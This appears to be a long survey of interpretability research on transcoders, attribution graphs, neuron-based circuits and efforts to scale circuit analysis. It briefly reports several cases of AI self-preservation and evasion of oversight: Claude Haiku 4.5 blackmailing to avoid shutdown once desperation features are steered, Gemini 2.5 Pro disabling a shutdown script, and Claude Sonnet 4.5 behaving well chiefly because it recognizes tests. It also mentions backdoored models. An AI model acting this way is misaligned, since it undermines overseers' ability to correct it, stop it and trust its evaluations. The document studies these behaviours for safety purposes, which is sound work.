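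Neurons are already part of the model, whereas researchers have to train an autoencoder for every layer they want to study and may have to retrain it whenever the model changes. This matters most to researchers studying how a model develops or what further training did to it. They can compare each neuron with the same neuron in the earlier version, while two separately trained lists of features may differ by chance. Describing neurons still takes work, but AI models now do it in bulk and have already described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

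Neurons cover only part of a transformer, however well they are described. The residual stream and the outputs of attention heads have no neurons, so reading them requires directions of some kind, learned or otherwise. Even within an MLP layer, the Arabic feature shows that a small model can represent something clearly without a dedicated neuron.

Some evidence from image models favors features. In a pilot, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared 100 random neurons with 100 random autoencoder features. An AI judge rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly generated pictures for each unit showed a shared concept. Neurons scored 2.24, and features scored substantially higher. The pictures show what activates a unit, so this test would miss a neuron like the "John" neuron, whose consistency is in its output.

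Neurons are a more faithful starting point than learned features, because a circuit made of neurons uses the model's real activations and needs no error term. The neurons' labels are still approximate, and a wrong label can mislead a reader as badly as a wrong feature. But the model computes with the neurons themselves, so a researcher can correct a label without retraining anything.

Neither neurons nor learned features have beaten simple trained classifiers at detection. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons in open models by their top examples, descriptions and outputs, and used them to flag harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind got a similar result with autoencoder features. Shone and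 Dunlap also found that neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering, which means adding a vector to change what the model does.

Training a classifier requires examples of what it should detect, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem doesn't have. Shone and Dunlap compared models before and after further training that gave them hidden behaviours, such as a backdoor activated by a trigger. Examining the neurons helped an auditor find those behaviours. They also studied models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, and examining the neurons helped show how.

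## What do attribution graphs show inside a production model?

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024 as its lightweight production model. In March 2025 it published two papers that explain some of the model's answers with circuits of learned features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Haiku. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model computed its next token.

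### Building a readable substitute

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as features, but it doesn't show how the layer computed those activations. A transcoder takes an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output, using a few learned features at a time. The features stand in for the neurons, so a researcher can follow one feature's effect on another without accounting for the layer's nonlinearity. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to study how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with a later year.

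Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a₁ + D_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output of its MLP layer. E and D are learned matrices. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training reduces the prediction error at every layer while penalizing active features.

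Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The team excluded easy prompts by keeping only those where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80 percent confidence.

A substitute that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular answer, so the researchers next correct it for a single prompt. At each layer and token, they add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong. They also hold the attention patterns and the normalization scale at their values in the original model. The output now matches the original model's exactly, but the error terms guarantee this, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

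### From influences to a graph

With those parts fixed, features affect one another linearly, up to their thresholds. The influence of one feature on another is

influence = activation of the first feature × weight between the two

The weight between two features adds up all the routes connecting them, through the residual stream and through attention heads. Suppose a "say Austin" feature gets 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "Texas" feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a "say a capital" feature and 0.3 from an error term. Its total input is 3.5, so it fires if its threshold is 2. "Texas" supplies 57 percent of the input, but without it the total drops to 1.5 and the feature switches off.

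Even a short prompt can produce millions of these influences, so the researchers prune the graph, keeping the features and connections that most affect the output, directly or through others. On one prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes, and about 70 percent of the important nodes' input came from features and tokens that remained in the graph. A setting that pruned less kept 236 nodes and raised the figure to 87 percent.

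Researchers then group similar features by hand. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for completing the acronym, so the team treated the three features as one group.

In the last step, the researchers return to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group of features, and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. They usually set a group to the negative of its normal activation, a stronger intervention than switching it off. They also try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. The way the intervention works guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so changes in the model's output are the best evidence.

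### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by first working out that Dallas is in Texas, or it could have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues found that a main path and a shortcut both contribute to the answer. In the main path, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin".

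Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

The team then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. In the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorized link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer, so the model must be able to look up a capital from a separate representation of the state. The swap doesn't show how much of the original answer came from the memorized link, though.

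### Choosing the rhyme first

Haiku writes one word at a time, but it seems to consider possible rhymes before starting a line of verse, rather than only when it reaches the end. Given a first line ending in "grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the first word of that line.

Those features also helped produce the word "like", which sets up a comparison with a rabbit. When the team suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. Steering towards "green" worked only at the line break.

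In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the injected word 70 percent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have lacked the right features for the other half, or Haiku may not always plan.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku gets 95 through two calculations. One estimates that the answer is around 92. The other works out the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Later features combine the two results.

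The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in an addition table. The model needs such entries because a feature fires when the sum of its inputs is large enough. A feature that detected "the total is 5" directly from the two numbers would have to fire for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But the combined inputs for those two pairs equal the combined inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature would also fire for at least one of the wrong pairs (taking the threshold as zero). The table entries avoid this by adding an intermediate step.

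When the team suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 with high confidence. The model kept its estimate of the answer's size but changed the last digit, as the graph predicted.

The same feature also fires in texts that don't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the publication year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the team replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is stronger evidence than the original sum, because the team had labelled the feature on simple addition problems and it also worked in a context nobody had planned to test.

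When Haiku was asked how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for the original answer shows no such procedure. Haiku probably learned to explain addition from written explanations, which needn't resemble the way it adds.

### The same circuit in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs, so the features that mattered most still differed between languages.

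The team replaced the "antonym" features in each language with "synonym" features from an English prompt. Haiku gave a synonym in the right language each time, though the features had to be set to about four to six times their normal strength. In a broader test on translated paragraphs, languages shared the most features in the middle layers. They shared more features in Haiku than in the 18-layer model, especially when their scripts differed. English remained something of a default, because the shared "say large" features had stronger direct effects on English words.

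### How much is missing?

These are successes that the researchers chose to publish. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The transcoders themselves leave a lot out:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Learned features | 10 million | 30 million |
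| Features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

An error term in the graph influences features, but researchers can't trace what caused it. When Haiku refused a malware request disguised with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so researchers couldn't find out why it refused. People who want to audit a model often care most about strange prompts like this one, which are also the kind of text transcoders have been trained on least.

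The graphs also show only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that fire by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to notice that these features are missing from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues did so by comparing that prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". This method works only if the researcher already suspects what to compare.

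Each graph covers a single prompt, and generalizing from one is hard. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The transcoder has fixed weights between features, which could in principle describe the model on every prompt, but many of the large weights have no effect because they connect features that never fire together. The team made sense of the fixed weights mainly for addition, where it could restrict the analysis to features active on two-digit sums.

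The team also measured how well the corrected substitute predicts the effects of interventions in the original model. One layer after a change, the predicted direction of the effect was fairly accurate, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The errors grew from layer to layer, and the predicted size of the effect could become badly wrong. A chain of two or three steps confirmed by an intervention is therefore much more believable than a whole graph.

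### Why did the head look there?

Because the original attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they leave some of the most interesting questions unanswered. For example, Haiku completes "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally" if an Aunt Sally has appeared earlier. The original graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the induction mechanism, which researchers had explained in tiny models in 2021.

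In July 2025 Kamath and colleagues filled part of this gap by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. The heads that retrieved "Sally" responded to features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the team stopped those heads from matching the "name of an aunt or uncle" features, Haiku predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". This required changing 3 to 10 percent of all the heads, apparently because other heads compensated when only a few were changed.

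The method also showed something the team hadn't expected about how Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour fitted, and another set did so when it didn't. Haiku didn't seem to recall the colour first and then compare. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in what these heads were matching changed the answer from yes to no.

On a multiple-choice question, attention heads found the right option with the help of "correct answer" features, but error terms hid much of how the model had computed those features. The new graphs also lack an advantage of the old ones, because they use autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so influences through MLP layers are no longer linear.

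### The right output by the wrong route

A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output, but it may compute that output differently from the layer. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how this can happen in a very simple case.

The layer to imitate computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately, which takes two ReLUs per input:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

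Transcoders normally found this solution. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, account for 5 percent of the training data. The usual solution needs three active features for that input. The transcoder instead learned a single feature that detected the whole input and produced the whole output, because this reduced the penalty on active features.

The output is still right, but the explanation is wrong. Changing the second input affects the first output in the transcoder but not in the real layer, so the two can disagree on new inputs. The difference shows up in the Jacobian, a table of how much each output responds to each input. Penalizing mismatches in the Jacobian during training removed the memorized feature. Olah called the note very preliminary and didn't test the remedy on a language model.

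Cross-layer transcoders have another way to take shortcuts. On a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders, trained one layer at a time, produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but if "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" reinforce each other over several layers of the model, the graph doesn't show it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that training generally rewards such shortcuts. In the discussion below the post, its author also mentions that these transcoders fail on memorized sequences, which should have been the easiest case, and can't yet explain why.

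### Counting characters on a curve

A set of features can describe a model's computation faithfully but clumsily. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. In its main example, the lines hold 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which needs 10 more with the space before it and the full stop after it. Haiku receives only tokens, so it has to infer the line width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

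The team found ten features for the character count, each covering a range such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. It then averaged the residual stream at every count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a smooth, twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variation. The ten features corresponded to points along this curve, and two or three features together represented the counts in between. When the researchers changed the activations within those six dimensions to match a different count, Haiku broke the line in a different place.

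A curve is useful because an attention head can rotate it. Take a simplified version in which a count of n is a point on a circle at an angle of 2n degrees, and line widths use the same circle. A head that rotates the counts by 10 degrees and then takes the dot product with the width gets these scores for a width of 50:

| Characters so far | Angle after rotation | Angle of the width | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
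| 5 | 20° | 100° | 0.17 |
| 25 | 60° | 100° | 0.77 |
| 45 | 100° | 100° | 1 |

The score peaks 5 characters before the limit, and would at any other width. If counts and widths were points on a straight line, the head could only multiply them. A count of 45 would then score higher with a width of 80 than with a width of 50, even though the 80-character line has much more room left.

Several of Haiku's heads similarly rotate the real curve by different amounts. Their combined output could distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, which one head alone couldn't do. The model then represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases that need a line break from those that don't.

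An attribution graph of the same computation shows dozens of features exciting and inhibiting one another, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". They first tried to explain the computation without the graph and failed, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent. They learned what to look for from the features, and then found a simpler explanation in the geometry. That second step took a lot of work. It was possible because a character count is an obvious number to plot, but nobody knows what to plot for most of what a language model represents.

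In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B, and found them when the model could compute the quantity from the tokens themselves. Tasks that required combining information across positions or extracting meaning produced higher-dimensional or incoherent patterns. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-break study on open models and found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model does the task.

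### Open tools and newer models

Anthropic released its circuit tracing tools for open models in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Goodfire tested the method on a mechanism that researchers already understood (*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*). Later, four teams jointly compared eleven types of transcoder, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*.

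Others have since extended the method:

- A team at Fudan University added readable attention components to the graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, as Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains.
- *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used the open tools to study planning.
- *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* replaced most of the hand grouping with an automatic procedure, and tested it on two circuits for capitals.
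- *DifFRACT* (2026) built graphs for models that generate images. It found that influence shifts from the text part of the model to the image part as a picture takes shape.

Researchers at Anthropic were still using cross-layer transcoders in May 2026 and reported a problem with feature labels. Two features seemed to mean "green", and both fired when a model was asked the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other did not change it. The second feature fed into features for writing colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer when the model was asked about the code for green.

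The team collected ten sets of these look-alike features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the one that mattered in each. The scores run from 0, which is perfect, and guessing averages 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the features' top examples, the usual basis for labels, which is barely better than guessing. Adding the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score modestly, to 0.355.

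The same problem came up in a safety test of Claude Haiku 4.5 in which an AI assistant can avoid a shutdown by blackmailing someone. Haiku 4.5 normally recognizes the test and refuses. The team strengthened several features related to desperation, and only one made the model resort to blackmail. That feature's connections had suggested that it was involved in acting on desperation, while the others led to features for discussing it.

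### Graphs made of neurons

The method does not require a transcoder. Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment with the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, and *ADAG* (2026) automatically generates descriptions for such neuron graphs. Ameisen and colleagues had compared neurons with transcoders in 2025 and found neurons clearly worse, both at reproducing the model and in automated ratings of interpretability.

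In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) explain part of that gap. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B, and at first got the same poor result. They then trained one linear correction to the layer's output. With this correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original model's than they were with transcoders, even though the corrected neurons reproduced the layer's output less accurately than transcoders did. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore improves its reconstruction without affecting the model's predictions.

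They also found that many transcoder features are copies of neurons, meaning that the feature reads from and writes to nearly the same directions as a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, copies accounted for 57.9 percent of feature activations in the smallest model and 82.8 percent in the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. The pattern held across most of the 13 open transcoders they examined.

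The features that copied neurons were also the most reliable. They tended to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, while most other features didn't. They accounted for most of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the real layer's, which Olah had proposed as a test for false mechanisms. So a late-layer graph of transcoder features is already largely a graph of neurons, and its other features are the most likely to be artefacts of training.

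Transcoders keep some advantages over neurons. Copies of neurons are much rarer in early layers. Neurons are also worse at picking out very specific things, such as two-word phrases. For 1,500 such phrases, the best transcoder feature's top example contained the right phrase 75.6 percent of the time, compared with almost never for neurons. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with far more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1 percent. Weaker activations were also harder to interpret for neurons than for transcoder features, although the strongest activations were about equally clear.

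Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a neuron graph for Gemma 3 27B in a state resembling distress, which they induced by giving the model impossible arithmetic puzzles and repeatedly rejecting its answers. They found neurons related to distress and apology. Because they had used Claude Haiku to filter the candidates for neurons that fit those themes, the graph shows that such neurons exist and contribute to the model's response, but it shows little about what else drove that response.

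## Can circuit analysis account for a whole large model?

Attribution graphs explain one prompt at a time. Scaling such methods to a whole model can mean handling more parameters, covering more behaviours, explaining a larger share of the computation, or using more human labour. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, an automatic search may work on a very large model but still leave people to explain what it found.

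### Multiple choice with 70 billion parameters

Researchers found many of the early circuits in GPT-2 small or even smaller models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same tools on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small.

They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of roughly 16,000 questions on subjects from high school biology to accounting. To answer one, a model has to work out which answer is right and then give the letter next to it. Smaller versions of Chinchilla couldn't find the letter:

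| Parameters | Accuracy, scored by letter | Accuracy, scored by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing would score 25 percent, so the 7-billion-parameter model had some of the knowledge but couldn't use it to pick the right letter. An artificial test required no knowledge and asked only for the letter of the option containing a given token. Only the largest model beat chance on it. The computation isn't necessarily hard. The team suspects the ability appears late because multiple-choice questions are rare in training text.

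Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla finds the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. They left it to later research to explain how the model works out which answer is right, and they used only questions from six subjects in which it does particularly well.

Direct logit attribution, plots of attention patterns and activation patching all carried over to the larger model, Chinchilla. For 128 questions, the team calculated how much each component added directly to the logit of the correct letter, compared with the average for A, B, C and D. Just 32 of Chinchilla's 5,120 attention heads and 13 of its 80 MLP layers together supplied 80 percent of the total positive effect. Because the measure compares the four letters only with one another, it misses whatever makes the model answer with a letter at all.

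The team then copied the activations of all 45 components from a run on one question into a run on a second question with a different right answer. Chinchilla mostly gave the letter that was right for the first question. When the team patched one component at a time, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation. Later layers may compensate for a change, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

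The 32 heads fell into four rough groups:

- **Correct letter heads** attend from the last token to the label of the right answer and copy it.
- **Uniform heads** attend about equally to all four labels.
- **Single letter heads** mostly attend to one particular label, whatever the answer is.
- **Amplification heads** attend to the last few tokens, late in the network, and may strengthen information that is already there.

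A label comes before the text of its answer, and attention reaches only backwards. The position of "B" therefore can't contain information about whether the text after it is right, so the correct letter heads need information from elsewhere to find the right label. Lieberum and colleagues found that other heads, which they called content gatherers, move information from the text of the right answer to the last token. The correct letter heads use this information in their queries to find the matching label. The team presented parts of this account as hypotheses. One head may use a different method, since a later label's position can contain information about the answers before it.

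### Does the head look for "B" or for the second item?

To find out what the correct letter heads match on, the researchers collected their queries and keys on 1,024 questions and subtracted the averages. They could then keep only three dimensions without hurting the heads' performance. In those dimensions, the keys for A, B, C and D formed four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries pointed towards the cluster for the right answer.

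Three dimensions are expected, because the centres of four clusters always fit in three dimensions once their average is subtracted. The more informative findings are that the queries and keys used the same three dimensions and that the heads worked without the others.

The team guessed that these dimensions represent an item's place in a list, so that B means "second item". They tested this by changing the prompts. Changing the punctuation between the options or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, Chinchilla did the task poorly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

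With unfamiliar labels, the queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions, but they were shorter. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so shortening both shrinks the differences between scores. Suppose the right label normally scores 6 more than each of the other three, so it gets 99 percent of the attention that goes to labels. If the query and the key are both half as long, the lead shrinks to 1.5 and the right label gets only 60 percent.

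The heads therefore represent partly "second item" and partly something specific to the letter B. Lieberum and colleagues wrote the heads' behaviour as a short program with variables such as "item number", but warned that these names are only approximately right. The program doesn't show what a head would do with options labelled 1, 2, C and D.

Researchers used standard tools to locate the relevant components in a 70-billion-parameter model, but had trouble saying precisely what one kind of attention head represents. The model's size doesn't seem to be the cause, since researchers have the same trouble with much smaller models.

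### Do larger models use the same circuits?

Automated searches also work on models much larger than GPT-2. In 2024 Adithya Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton applied edge pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 13 billion parameters. The task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "True and not False". They found one circuit for prompts that gave an instruction and another for prompts that gave examples. Each circuit left out more than 99.96 percent of the model's edges and matched the full model's performance, and the two overlapped substantially. But even 0.04 percent of the edges is 400 for every million in the full model, and researchers still have to explain them.

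If large models work like small ones, researchers can do much of that explaining on small models. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested this premise by looking for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using snapshots from across 300 billion tokens of training. The four tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), completing a range of years, subject-verb agreement, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. For each snapshot, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

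Models of different sizes learned each task after about the same number of tokens, and past a certain size, more parameters didn't speed up learning. On IOI, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned more slowly than the mid-sized ones. The relevant heads also appeared at similar points in training, with induction heads forming soon after 2 billion tokens and name movers between 2 and 8 billion. Individual heads sometimes lost their roles later in training, but the overall procedure for IOI stayed the same.

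Some details differ between models. Heads that suppress repeated names make IOI harder in GPT-2 small, where they lower the correct name's score, but help in Pythia, where they lower the wrong name's score. Circuits in larger models also had more components, so tracing the same procedure takes more work.

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can learn, and all but the weakest models ended up about equally good at them. The results therefore don't show how a large model does something that small ones can't, such as finding the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, which Chinchilla can do.

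### Is the design of attention more important than size?

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that how concentrated a circuit is depends more on the design of the attention layers than on the number of parameters. Each head in the Pythia models has its own queries, keys and values, whereas in Qwen2.5 several heads share one set of keys and values, a design called grouped-query attention that saves memory. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model has 28 heads in each layer but only four sets of keys and values.

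For three tasks, Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, in order of importance, until the model had lost 80 percent of its performance:

| Model | IOI | Repeated random tokens | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | no circuit found | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

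(The paper gives two different figures for facts in the smallest Qwen model.)

Within each family, the numbers don't rise steadily with size, which is evidence against the common assumption that bigger models always distribute computation over more heads. The gap between the families is harder to interpret because Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data and methods. Venkatesh acknowledges that only comparing matched models could isolate the effect of attention.

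The removals aren't equivalent either. Removing one shared set of values disrupts every head that uses it, so a single removal in Qwen can be a much bigger change than one in Pythia. In the two larger Qwen models, removals in the first layer broke both IOI and factual recall. That could mean that one head does the task, or that all later processing depends on something in that layer, in which case damaging it would ruin almost any task. Removing heads from other layers did no such damage, but that is consistent with both explanations, so the ease of breaking these circuits doesn't show that they are easy to understand.

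### A short list of behaviours

The tasks in these studies are narrow. Most end with a single token, and the researchers know in advance which answers are correct. They can also write a second prompt that differs in one respect, which patching requires. Even the Chinchilla study, whose benchmark spans dozens of subjects, explains only how the model finds the letter of its answer.

The behaviours that worry safety researchers are rarely like this. An AI agent may read files, run programs and write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it does something harmful. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, points out that most existing techniques struggle here. One reason is that a model picks each token partly at random and then reads it back as input. Methods that estimate all effects at once rely on derivatives, which can't pass through that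 random choice, so they can't trace an influence through it. A circuit can explain why the model chose one token, but a harmful action may depend on reasoning that developed over many tokens.

### How much of a large model has anyone explained?

There is no agreed figure for how much of a large model circuit analysis explains, and the quoted figures measure different things. The 45 components identified in Chinchilla are 0.9 percent of its heads and MLP layers, and they account for one step of one task. Cammarata's 90 percent is a share of neuron poles, while Jacob Hilton's 0.01 percent refers to the inner workings of leading models as a whole.

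In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao describes tests that would measure coverage more directly. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal view. One test, similar to Goodfire's simulation test, replaces the model's real activations with ones predicted from written explanations, and the model has to perform as well as before. Another, causal scrubbing, swaps activations between inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.

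Leo Gao wrote that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strictest versions of such tests. Goodfire's simulations were an easier test because they replaced one neuron at a time and covered only its strong activations.

Researchers may explain half of a model and still score zero if the test requires the whole model to keep working. The problem also affects small models. In January 2026, the post *AlgZoo* presented models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that were still uninterpreted.

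### Can AI agents do the work?

People did most of the explaining in the best-known circuit studies, but AI agents now do some of this work, such as describing neurons.

An experiment on training methods suggests that agents could do more. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. The agents searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried to improve its scores. Their best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to work on the same benchmarks. Starting from human ideas didn't help the agents.

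Those agents didn't analyse circuits. Chen and colleagues chose problems for which a public benchmark can show whether a fix works, and circuit analysts have no such benchmark. Faithfulness scores are a poor substitute because a circuit can score perfectly and still miss the known mechanism. An agent told to maximize faithfulness could produce thousands of such circuits.

Claude Opus 4.7's trouble with look-alike features showed that labels have a similar problem. Agents have made it easy to produce descriptions and candidate circuits, but there is much less evidence that checking them has become easy too.

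### The case for reading the whole network

Cammarata makes the most optimistic case for understanding whole networks. He argues that if most neurons are readable, interpretability can become ordinary science, in which people and large numbers of agents propose explanations and test them on the network.

He also cites his retrained InceptionV1 as an example, calling it "the first non-trivial neural network I feel I mostly understand". If language models grow as that network did, by gaining more specific neurons, a bigger model would have a larger vocabulary of neurons without being more confusing.

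The number of active neurons is a serious objection. By inneratom-ai's count for Gemma 3 27B, a complete account of even one prediction would have to cover about 286,000 of them. In Cammarata's favour, nobody needs to read the whole account at once. Engineers can find the part of a large computer program that causes a fault, even when the program is too long for one person to keep in mind. They can do this because programmers divide their code into parts with limited connections, and it isn't clear how far a trained network divides up like that.

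Understanding more of the network may be worth the effort even if useful results come slowly. Leo Gao compares it to using a debugger, a tool that shows what each part of a program is doing as it runs. Without one, a programmer adds print statements to the code and guesses from the output, often relying on assumptions that turn out to be wrong. Similarly, looking inside a model could distinguish between explanations that predict the same outputs, such as that the model is really well behaved or that it is scheming.

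Gao also argues that if nobody knows why a safety method works, nobody can predict when it will stop working on future models. Researchers who know why it works have a better chance of noticing when that reason no longer applies.

OpenAI has tried to make models easier to understand fully by changing how it trains them. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, which it published in November 2025, describes training that forces most of a model's weights to zero. Each neuron then has few connections, which is meant to make the computations simpler and easier to trace. Leo Gao says the circuits for some simple behaviours in these models contain only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, the single numbers that make up a head's vectors. By comparison, the 26 heads in the IOI circuit have 1,664 channels in total. A person can often understand one of the sparse circuits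 in a day.

However, these are new models built for the purpose, and neurons picked at random from them are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. Gao hopes to work up to an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, and to apply what researchers learn from it to GPT-2. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* calls the project "a very ambitious bet". Gao thinks it could also help with existing models, for instance by linking a sparse model to a small part of what an ordinary one does, but this is still a proposal.

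### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

By contrast, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind no longer aims for complete reverse engineering. In December 2025 it announced that it now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on concrete tasks.

The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 percent because it had become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that represented being tested, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. They got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them. The researchers didn't have to understand the rest of the model to show that the tests were misleading.

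Sometimes the team didn't need to look inside the model to explain its behaviour. While working through a list of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. After they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, it always complied.

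Google DeepMind also gives reasons to doubt that near-complete reverse engineering is within reach:

- Features may overlap across several layers, so studying one layer at a time can miss them.
- Learned features leave approximation errors that show no sign of going away.
- Models compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes causal tests hard to interpret.
- Agents that use tools over many turns make the computation far more complicated.

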